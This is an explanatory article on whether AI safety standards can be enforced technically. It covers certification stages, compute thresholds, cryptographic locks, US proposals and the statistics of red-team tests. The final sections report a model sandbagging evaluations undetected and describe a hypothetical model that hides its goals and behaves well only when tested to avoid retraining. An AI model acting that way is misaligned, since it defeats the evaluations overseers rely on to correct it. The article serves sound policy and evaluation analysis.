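# Technically enforced AI safety standards: can certification before training or release work in one country alone?

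## What it means to enforce a safety standard technically

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that specifies which AI models it covers and what a developer must show or do before training those models further or releasing them. *Safety standards*, an early essay on the idea, describes a rule for models capable of autonomous replication, meaning that they could host themselves and earn enough to pay their own computing bills. Before deploying such a model, its developer must spend at least 5% of the training cost on security audits over one month. The essay compares the regulator to the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires safety tests of many drugs before companies can sell them.

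Law alone can enforce a rule like that, through inspections, fines and courts. Technical enforcement adds checks that machines carry out. For example, a server might load a model only if it comes with a valid certificate, or a processor might produce a signed record of what it is running. Such checks are appealing partly because regulators now rely mostly on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the approaches of the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on developers' own figures for how much computing went into a model, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

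### From data to updates

A company begins developing a model by gathering and filtering text, code, images and other material. A check at this stage would examine that data, such as whether the developer removed instructions for making weapons.

Next, in the main training run, software feeds the data through the model piece by piece and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model's predictions improve. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

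Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, so multiplying 1.5 by 2.2 and then adding 0.7 takes two. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need under twelve days. Training on that scale takes a large building and a lot of electricity, which is why Ansari counts computing power among the few ingredients of AI that outsiders can detect.

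A regulator could require developers to get a training authorization before they start a run or continue it past a set number of FLOP. In a comment on US policy in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, from the US telecommunications and information policy agency NTIA, the organization SaferAI argued that most risk assessment should happen at this stage, because general-purpose systems cost so much to train and can be dangerous during training. But before training there is no model to test, so a regulator would have to judge the developer's plans and security, along with forecasts from smaller models. Such forecasts sometimes work. *Safety standards* notes that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's coding ability from its training requirements.

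After the main run, the developer trains the model further, on much less data, to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Staff then test it, sometimes alongside an independent evaluator, an outside organization that probes the model or examines the developer's safety claims. This is a natural point for a check because there is now a model to examine. But the developer can already use the model internally by this stage, and a check at release comes too late to cover that use.

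A developer can release a model in steps. *Safety standards* lists several points at which a rule could hold a developer back, including raising the number of users, letting the model write to the internet, and publishing the weights. While a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it. Any check on the developer has to come before publication, because the company cannot recall the copies afterward.

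Developers also update models by retraining them, compressing them to save money, and changing the filters and tools around them, and any of these changes may affect safety. A provider could also serve a different model from the one an auditor certified, and users would have no way to tell, as the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore requires checks at several stages. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign it must judge whether the risks are acceptable before going on with development or deployment, and must keep safety measures in place for as long as the model is in use.

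### Duties, permissions and locks

The weakest way to enforce any of these checks is to require them in writing and punish violations afterwards. Suppose the rule requires certain tests for any model that can help design a weapon, and a developer skips them. If someone later finds that the model has this ability, the regulator fines the company. *Safety standards* sees some merit in this, because a developer who is unsure whether the rule covers a model has a reason to test it, or to follow the rule just in case. But a fine depends on someone finding the breach, and it comes after the model has been in use.

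A stronger form is prior permission, under which the developer must not take some step until a condition is met. For example, a regulator may have to accept a written argument that the system is safe, or paid attackers may have to spend an agreed sum over an agreed number of months without finding a specified kind of failure. Permission to offer a model to users is called a release approval. The US government used something close to it in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw two models temporarily. If the regulator doesn't act in time, the developer can release the model under a duty but not under a permission rule. A developer willing to break the law can still take the step without permission.

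The strongest form of technical enforcement is a lock that prevents a system from running without proof of permission. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a small working version. When training finishes, software computes a fingerprint of the model file and signs it. Before a server loads the model, it checks that the fingerprint is unchanged, that the signature is valid and appears in a public log, and that the accompanying record satisfies the operator's policy, for example on approved training data. If any check fails, loading stops. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes putting a similar lock in graphics chips or their software.

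The prototype's operator chose to install the check and could remove it. That is fine for a company guarding against its own mistakes or against tampering by others. Binding an unwilling operator is a much harder engineering problem, because the check has to be somewhere the operator cannot access. Either kind of check enforces the decision it is given, even if that decision is wrong.

### Tools for proving things about a model

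A lock needs proof that a machine can check, and most proposals draw on the same handful of tools from cryptography and chip design.

The fingerprint in the prototype above is a **hash**, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any size. One older formula turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string that begins b89c551c. Changing "dog" to "cog" gives a string that begins 60983bb8. *FIPS PUB 180*, the US government's hashing standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that any change to the input will almost certainly change the hash, and that finding two inputs with the same hash is beyond practical computing. So a developer who alters one weight among billions gets a file that no longer matches its certificate. But a hash carries no information about how the model behaves, so a model and a compressed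 copy of it may give nearly the same answers and still have unrelated hashes.

A **digital signature** ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another that matches it. Producing the signature takes the secret key, but anyone can check it with the public one. NIST's *Digital Signatures* says this provides assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose an evaluator signs the line "the model with hash b89c551c passed the test on 3 March". If the developer then changes the date or the hash, the signature is no longer valid. It would still be valid if the evaluator had tested carelessly or lied.

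A **trusted execution environment**, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. It lets an auditor test a model without seeing the developer's weights, and it hides the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on the answers. Both sides send their files, encrypted, into the TEE, the test runs there, and only the score comes out. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a small open-weight model in *Attestable Audits*. Both sides still have to trust the company that made the hardware.

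They also need some assurance that the TEE is genuine and is running the agreed test, not a program that prints "passed" every time. **Attestation** provides this assurance through a signed statement from hardware or software that identifies exactly which code or model it is running. The chip hashes the code as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract from it. A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives internet engineers a common vocabulary for attestation. It mentions a bank whose computers might refuse to deal with any machine not known to be in a good state. In another example, a manufacturer sends the key to an encrypted AI model only to devices that pass, which is already a kind of lock. The document refers to a good state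 "for some value of 'good'". Attestation establishes which program is running, but a person or an agency still has to decide which programs are acceptable.

Customers of large AI services cannot yet rely on any of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, which businesses use to access AI models, lets customers run a model inside a TEE through its ordinary interface.

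A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If Anna draws a card from a full deck, keeps it face down, and wants to prove that it is red, she can go through the rest of the deck and lay out all 26 black cards. Her card must then be red, but nobody learns which red card it is. Similarly, a developer could prove that an answer came from the model with a particular hash while keeping the weights secret. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats such proofs as a separate approach from secure hardware, with the advantage that nobody needs to trust a chip maker. However, according to Schnabl and colleagues, existing proofs of this kind for a model's answers are orders of magnitude slower than their own method.

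### Web browsers and phones

Most people already use locks built from these tools. When a browser opens a site over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, it looks for a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority. Let's Encrypt is one such authority. According to its *How It Works*, a site's operator proves control of the domain, for example by placing a given file at a given address. Let's Encrypt looks for the file from several points on the network and, if it is there, signs a certificate that links the domain to the site's public key.

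The browser enforces the standard by warning users about or blocking sites whose certificates it doesn't trust. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the terms on which Chrome accepts a certificate authority, and users may see warnings or error pages when a certificate comes from an authority Chrome has not accepted. Google can also withdraw its acceptance. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, after what Google described as a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises. From August 2025, visitors to a site using one of those new certificates would see a full-page warning, although a company could override the block on its own machines.

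iPhones go further by running only code signed with a certificate that Apple issued, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. Even an app that a business writes for its own staff needs confirmation from Apple the first time it opens. Outside the EU, every app must also come from the App Store, after automated and human review, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*.

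The forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* suggests that an AI model could need a certificate to get computing power, much as a website needs one to win visitors. It overstates what a basic web certificate proves when it says that the certificate shows a site handles its users' data safely. Aas (2015), writing as head of the organization behind Let's Encrypt, explained in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that such a certificate shows only that a key belongs to a domain, so a fraudster's site can have a valid one. For some years, Let's Encrypt refused certificates to sites that Google had flagged as dangerous, but it dropped that check in January 2019. Two of Aas's reasons for doubting such checks also apply to AI models: a site's content can change much faster than anyone can issue or revoke certificates, and bad actors can shop around for the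 laxest issuer.

The deeper problem with the comparison is that model safety, unlike encryption, has no agreed test. NIST tests encryption software by sending it inputs and checking the outputs. It doesn't need to see the code, because each input has a known correct output. Nothing similar exists for the safety of a general-purpose model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act, NIST's guidance on AI risk and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and finds that none of them defines acceptable risk in numbers or provides a technical method for verifying that a system meets such a limit. The forum post acknowledges this problem and suggests certifying only that a model is the unaltered original. Hashes and signatures can prove that, but the proof helps only if the original was safe.

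The phone is arguably the better comparison, because Apple's review is also a judgement. Apple claims only that its review helps ensure that apps generally work as described and have no obvious bugs, yet the phone's lock enforces the result exactly. An exact lock can therefore be worth having even when the judgement behind it is inexact, provided that one wrong approval does limited harm. People who want safety standards for powerful AI mostly fear that the harm would not be limited. Users also have little reason to defeat a browser's check, because it protects them, whereas somebody determined to run an uncertified model would have a strong reason to defeat the lock and may own the machine.

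### Two separate questions

Debates about such schemes tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether anyone can reliably check whether a model meets the standard, whether the developer trained it as declared, and whether the model that users reach is the one that passed. This question is about evidence and engineering, and it would be the same under a single world government.

The other question is whether one country's check can achieve anything while other countries have none. Even a flawless check might not affect the most dangerous model if it binds only domestic companies, because someone could build that model abroad or publish its weights. But if the country is home to the leading developers, or is a market they depend on, a crude check might still change a good deal.

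## Which models are covered and what they must show

A safety standard consists of a trigger, which determines which models are covered, and obligations for their developers. For example, a standard might cover any model that can help someone build a biological weapon, and require its developer to keep the weights in a certified data center. A standard can fail because its trigger misses models it should cover or because its obligations are too easy to meet.

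### Triggers

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so most proposals use training compute as a stand-in. A developer can calculate this in advance, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

Anthropic's (2026) framework, written mainly for the US government, sets the compute threshold for coverage at 10²⁵ FLOP. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, sets it at 10²⁶, as does *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). All three also take account of the developer's size. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on tests of a model's hacking ability instead of compute or developer size.

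| Proposal | Training compute | Size of developer | Changing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | An agency reviews it at least once a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | More duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; most duties above $5 billion and $10 billion | A Commerce Department official can raise it but not lower it |
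| ARI | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $100 million on training in the past year | A regulator reviews it on a fixed cycle |
| White House order | None | None | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count |

The tenfold gap between the two compute thresholds amounts to roughly two years of progress. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models in the way the US approves aircraft designs, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 27 months (8 × log₂10). Chips are also getting cheaper. The proposal reports a forecast, based on both trends, that the cost of a model with the abilities of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028.

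This gives a regulator reason to lower the threshold, because smaller runs start to produce dangerous models, and reason to raise it, because more small firms can afford to cross it. The FRONTIER Act allows the regulator only to raise it. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stay outside the bill's definition until Congress changed the law. Biometric Update reported that an earlier bill let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but required Congress to approve it.

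Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation. They train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains some of the large one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Its definition doesn't mention the compute behind another model whose answers served as training data, so a capable distilled model could stay well below 10²⁶. Anthropic wants channels through which developers can report attempts to copy their models this way. Such reporting may prevent some copying, but it doesn't make the standard apply to the copies.

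Counting fine-tuning compute closes one loophole. Otherwise, a company could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, call the model finished, and add another 2 × 10²⁵ later. But fine-tuning can have a large effect with little compute, since a short run can remove a model's refusals. Some improvements need no training. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This improved every sufficiently capable model at once, and no compute threshold would have detected the change.

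Revenue and spending are easy to check from a company's accounts, and using them spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but they are weak evidence about the model. Coverage also depends on whether a rule requires both. Anthropic would cover a developer that passes the compute threshold and has either high revenue or high research spending. The FRONTIER Act requires both for its "large" tier, so a laboratory that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing wouldn't qualify. It would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or a yearly audit.

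Measured ability is closest to what regulators care about. Under the White House order, officials develop classified tests for advanced cyber abilities, and developers can ask whether a model they are working on is over the threshold. Developers can't easily train a model for the tests because the questions are secret. But the order covers only hacking, and participation is voluntary. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that refuses to write malware may write it readily once someone removes the refusals, so a sensible definition of an ability includes whatever a determined person could get out of the model on a given budget. A whole industry working for months will often get more out of a model than the developer's testers did.

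It seems best to use compute to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what else they must do. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), defines covered models by both training volume and capability. ARI wants the regulator to move to a capability-based definition once a workable one exists, and Anthropic suggests that such a threshold may make sense over time.

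### The risks that count

Anthropic names four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Other lists overlap with this one. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. ARI adds explosives and harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations by foreign states.

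The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed by providing weapons help that isn't publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An influence operation that swung an election would probably not qualify.

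These lists are narrower than the one in *Certified Safe*, which also covered bias and misinformation and suggested that a model for the general public might have to score well on a standard test of bias. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's blueprint, calls the focus on catastrophe the blueprint's most consequential framing choice. A short list is easier to administer, but Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure two of its central risks, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although several of its provisions depend on the term.

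### What counts as passing

The simplest thing a developer can show is that its model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, testers try hard to get the model to help make a pathogen, and it can't. This condition is attractive because it doesn't depend on safeguards, so a thief who steals the weights doesn't get the ability either. However, fewer models will meet the condition as they improve, and testers may miss an ability because they gave up too early.

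Once a model has the ability, its developer can try to show that the safeguards hold under attack. The standard must define in advance what counts as a failure and how much effort the attackers put in. Even a good result can soon be out of date. According to Sexton, Anthropic's models were temporarily withdrawn in June 2026 after another company found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5, and alerted officials. Showing that safeguards hold is close to useless for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

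Safeguards also stop mattering if someone steals the weights, so many proposals include a security condition. *Certified Safe* proposes grading data centers by the attackers they can withstand, from moderately skilled hackers to state agencies, and allowing more capable models only in the more secure ones. Anthropic wants developers to protect the whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff, and to test their defenses regularly by attacking them. Security has to be in place before training ends, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist.

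A standard can also require only that the developer follow a process. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer publishes a safety framework and hires an auditor each year to check that it followed the framework. An auditor can do this even where no good safety test exists, but a developer can pass by following a bad process. ARI therefore separates compliance (whether the developer does what its framework requires) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). In its plan, only the government judges adequacy, against minimum standards that can be raised at each review but not lowered.

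Finally, a regulator can ask for a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Certified Safe* describes a format, taken from other safety-critical industries, that arranges the argument as a tree of claims. The top claim might be that a chat service won't help a novice make a nerve agent. The smaller claims under it might be that the model refuses such requests, that a filter catches most of what gets past the refusals, and that staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. The layout helps a reader find the weakest step, but someone still has to decide whether that step is strong enough.

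Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private verifiers assess whether the largest covered developers take enough precautions for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this approach because it doesn't fix technical standards in law and can change as models do. That flexibility also means two honest verifiers could disagree about the same evidence. The test also allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one, which may be right but isn't what most people mean by "safe".

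### The aviation model

*Certified Safe* includes these conditions in a complete procedure, borrowed mostly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new type of aircraft. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would oversee a model from the first plans until after its release.

The developer first reports how much compute it plans to use. If the total is above 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator opens a certification project and usually appoints a board of officials and independent experts. It can also open one for a smaller model if the design is unusual.

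Next, the developer applies for a training authorization. The application describes the model, its training data, its planned uses, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centers. The developer must also predict, with a margin of error, how well the model will score on particular tests at several points during training. It has a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating the scores means paying for precautions it doesn't need, and underestimating them risks a pause in training.

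During the training run, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model and tests them. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its forecasts and may have to tighten security. In an extreme case, the board can pause the run, for example if the model matches the best existing systems only a third of the way through training.

Meanwhile the regulator and the developer agree on a **certification basis**, a list of requirements for the finished model, and on a plan of tests to show that it meets each one. In aviation, these lists are very specific. Emergency lights must give enough light for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the usual rules. For AI, if early tests suggested that a model could use the internet on its own, the regulator could add a requirement that it obey websites'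 instructions to automated visitors.

Leaving the list until this stage lets the regulator respond to surprises. But it also means the developer is negotiating over the tests it must pass when a very expensive model is nearly ready, which makes it harder for the regulator to insist on demanding ones.

After training, the developer carries out the tests. Officials watch some of them, repeat an unannounced sample, and may run their own private tests with full access to the model. If the model fails, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model, or ask to release it in a more limited setting. If it passes, the developer receives a deployment card that lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal. The certificate doesn't need regular renewal, but the developer must keep testing the model with the latest techniques, report incidents, and admit inspectors. The regulator can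 suspend or revoke the certificate.

*Certified Safe* rates secret training runs as a fairly shallow problem because projects of that size are hard to hide. The problems it rates as deep include writing a complete list of requirements and finding tests that show a model meets each one. This is a big concession, because a certificate is only as reliable as the list and tests behind it. Even aviation, with decades of experience, sometimes gets this wrong. According to the proposal, Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX in 2014 and covered up what it knew about unsafe systems.

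The 2026 proposals kept the outside scrutiny and the duties after release, but dropped most of the earlier steps. None of them requires a training authorization. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because a large developer must register and pay a fee before it can develop a frontier model, but registration only involves giving details such as owners, addresses and contacts. The proposals also drop the forecasts of ability during training, although ARI would have developers send the government quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, which might give some warning of a jump in abilities. Developers would write their own safety frameworks instead of negotiating a certification basis, but ARI and the FRONTIER Act would both set minimum requirements.

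Certificates for individual models have mostly disappeared too. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act report on a developer's framework and practices at least every six months, and Sexton objects that nobody has to decide whether a particular model should reach the public. His memo would restore that decision. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its June blueprint proposed a mandatory government evaluation before release, although the evaluator couldn't block the model. By September the company was asking Congress for mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

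Dropping the training authorization makes a scheme much cheaper, and officials no longer have to judge forecasts. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first version might check models only before release. The drawback is that no outsider has to approve the security of a training run before it produces a model that could be stolen.

### A certified model changes

Suppose a regulator certifies a model as a chat assistant in March. In June, the developer fine-tunes it on thousands of solved programming problems, connects it to a web browser and a command line, and halves the price.

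Fine-tuning a certified model to program better changes its file, so the file no longer matches the certificate. It may also make the model better at hacking, and training on new material can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The developer should therefore repeat the tests of hacking ability and of the safeguards before release. For biology, a small sample of the tests would probably be enough.

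Adding the tools means the model needs a new certificate, even if the developer has done no fine-tuning. In March the model could only describe an attack on a server, but in June, with the tools, it can carry one out. Checking the file's hash wouldn't detect this change because adding tools doesn't alter the weights.

A cut in the price of using a model is nearly harmless if it comes from faster chips. If the developer achieved it by storing the weights less precisely, the model has changed a little and someone should check that it still behaves as it did. A lower price also lets attackers make more attempts for the same money. If a trick gets past the safeguards once in every thousand tries and each try costs ten cents, an attacker with $100 gets 1,000 tries and a 63% chance of at least one success. At five cents a try, the attacker gets 2,000 tries and an 86% chance. A developer whose safeguards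 passed comfortably should only have to notify the regulator of the price cut, but one whose safeguards passed narrowly on a fixed attack budget may no longer pass.

The proposals only partly answer this. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer who fine-tunes a released model to fix a safety problem notifies the regulator and keeps the model in service, with some repeat testing if the change is significant. The paper has no separate rule for fine-tuning that adds abilities. Giving the model tools would need approval if its deployment card allowed only chat.

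The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification". This means a significant change in how it deploys the model, such as a new feature, that makes a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The browser and command line would probably qualify, and the price cut probably wouldn't. It's unclear whether the fine-tuning would, because the definition concerns deployment and its example is letting others fine-tune the model. The rule is also somewhat circular, since it requires an assessment whenever a change makes one necessary. The bill leaves the criteria to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write them. Under any criteria, the developer would have to publish a report but wouldn't need anyone's permission.

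Anthropic would require a new system card, a public document on a model's abilities and tests, when a model is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything the developer has already deployed, or when its safeguards are materially weaker than those on a comparable earlier model. The June model might need no card if the same company had already deployed a model that was better at hacking. A developer could also make ten small improvements, each immaterial compared with the previous version, and end up with a very different model. The risk reports that Anthropic wants every six months should show the combined change, but perhaps months after release. It would be safer to compare every update with the last fully tested version, in this case the one from March.

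## How much a passed test proves

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 requests for help with a weapon, and the model refuses every one. This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because a model that helps with one in every 2,000 such requests on average would still refuse all 1,000 about 61% of the time. Most pass conditions depend on test results like this one.

### Counting clean tests

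Let p be the chance that the model fails any one test, and assume the tests are independent. The chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly when p is large. An evaluator who accepts an error probability of δ can therefore rule out every p that makes (1 − p)ⁿ smaller than δ. Solving for p gives the bound:

p < 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the failure rate after n clean tests is below roughly 3/n. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how many clean tests it takes to rule out various failure rates, and how often a model at each rate would still pass a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

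| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out (95% confidence) | Chance of passing 520 tests anyway | Failures a day at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 100 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean tests, and a system with that rate answering 10 million requests a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day. Getting below one failure a day would take about 30 million clean tests. The last column assumes that every request is of the kind tested. If only one request in 10,000 concerns weapons, the same system gets 1,000 such requests a day and fails on one about every ten days. One failure every ten days would be terrible if it gave out working instructions for a pathogen, though it would be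 excellent if it were only an insult.

These are minimum numbers. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the same formula to laser sensors that detect objects, points out that any failure raises the number of tests required. With one failure, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000.

The 95% means that a model that fails 1 in 10,000 times would pass the whole test only 5% of the time. A developer who fails, makes a trivial change and tries again with fresh prompts gets another 5% chance, and after twenty attempts the chance of at least one pass is 64%. A certifier therefore needs to know about every attempt. Kaur wants developers to register the test and its pass criteria in advance.

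### Where the bound stops holding

The prompts in real tests are rarely independent. Test writers often take one harmful request and reword it 25 times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur corrects for this with a standard method from survey statistics. If 30,000 prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the test is as informative as one with about 8,800 independent prompts, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900.

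A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times on each prompt and found that a single run disagreed with the majority verdict about 7.5% of the time. Turning the randomness down doesn't necessarily remove the failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% in another small model at the least random setting. Both models are far weaker than the ones a standard would cover, but those stronger models probably also need to be tested more than once on each prompt.

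The result also depends on the grader, usually another AI model, which decides whether an answer was harmful. If it misses half of the harmful answers, the true failure rate could be twice the calculated bound.

Users also make different requests than testers do. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary conversations, and real attacks may look more like the test prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. If no kind of request is more than 50 times as common among users as in the test, the failure rate in use is still at most 50 times the rate in the test. But if users make a kind of request that the test left out, the test puts no limit on how often the model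 fails at it.

Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for failures instead of meeting them at random. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it and post it online, and then the average failure rate over random prompts is almost irrelevant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly accounts for this with a test that gives an automated attacker a limited number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. The card also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in material from third parties, up from 96.23% for earlier models, but about one attack in 480 still worked.

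Skilled attackers can also make a test far more informative. In Kaur's illustrative example, a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe go up ninefold. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the team would break even an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure improves the odds only one and a half times. Evaluators can measure how often the team breaks an unsafe model by having it attack a model known to have the weakness. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report how well their testers do against them. An attack campaign also counts as one test even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

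Finally, the bound applies only to the version tested. Developers can easily rerun 30,000 automated prompts after an update, but repeating the expert attacks would take months, so they will be tempted to carry those results over to the new version.

### Certifying to a stated failure rate

Levy and Perl want to base certificates on this kind of statistics. A public authority would first decide what failure rate is acceptable and over what range of conditions, such as glare on a camera or a reworded question. This is a political choice, like setting a speed limit. An evaluator would then test whether the system stays below that rate, without needing to see inside it. China already sets numeric pass rates for some chatbot tests.

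The case study is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Its target, taken from aviation, is at most one failure in a billion hours. The authority divides this allowance among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. The evaluator then takes images in which the system correctly sees a pedestrian, adds many random disturbances to each, and records the system's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the evaluator can use the curve to calculate the chance that a wrong answer outscores the correct one. Finally, the evaluator averages this chance over the images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

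Levy and Perl's case study is a proof of concept, and they certify no real system. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many images are needed to test for a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence. The number is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73 million years at a thousand images a second. A simpler bound, which applies if no test fails, would need 4.6 billion images. The procedure also starts with images the system already gets right, so it ignores pedestrians that the system misses in perfect conditions.

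The method fits language models less well. When researchers added random typos to text, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, which the guarantee requires. The estimates were still close, within 0.17 percentage points of the true value, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, which account for most of the concern about weapons and hacking.

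The useful part of the proposal is that it separates the two decisions. If the authority publishes an acceptable failure rate first, a developer can't choose a convenient one after seeing the results, and anyone who repeats the measurement can challenge the certificate.

### Abilities that are present or absent

A single success can prove that a model has an ability. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Further testing could show how reliable this ability is, but it could not show that Astra lacks it.

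It is much harder to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to prove that it has one. When testers don't find the capability, they may have given up too early or used the wrong tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when told to. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, the company wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

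Tests are therefore more useful for triggering obligations than for lifting them. If testers find a dangerous ability, a regulator can safely require stronger security. If they don't, the regulator can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers missed it.

### Hidden aims

A model's aims are even harder to test for than its abilities. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company policies. They argued that such rules increasingly call for evidence that watching a model's behavior can't provide, such as evidence that it has no hidden objectives.

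Suppose one model has the goals its developer intended, while another has different goals but behaves well until a test is over because it has worked out that misbehaving would get it retrained. If the second model can always recognize a test, both models will produce the same transcripts, and running more tests won't reveal which is which.

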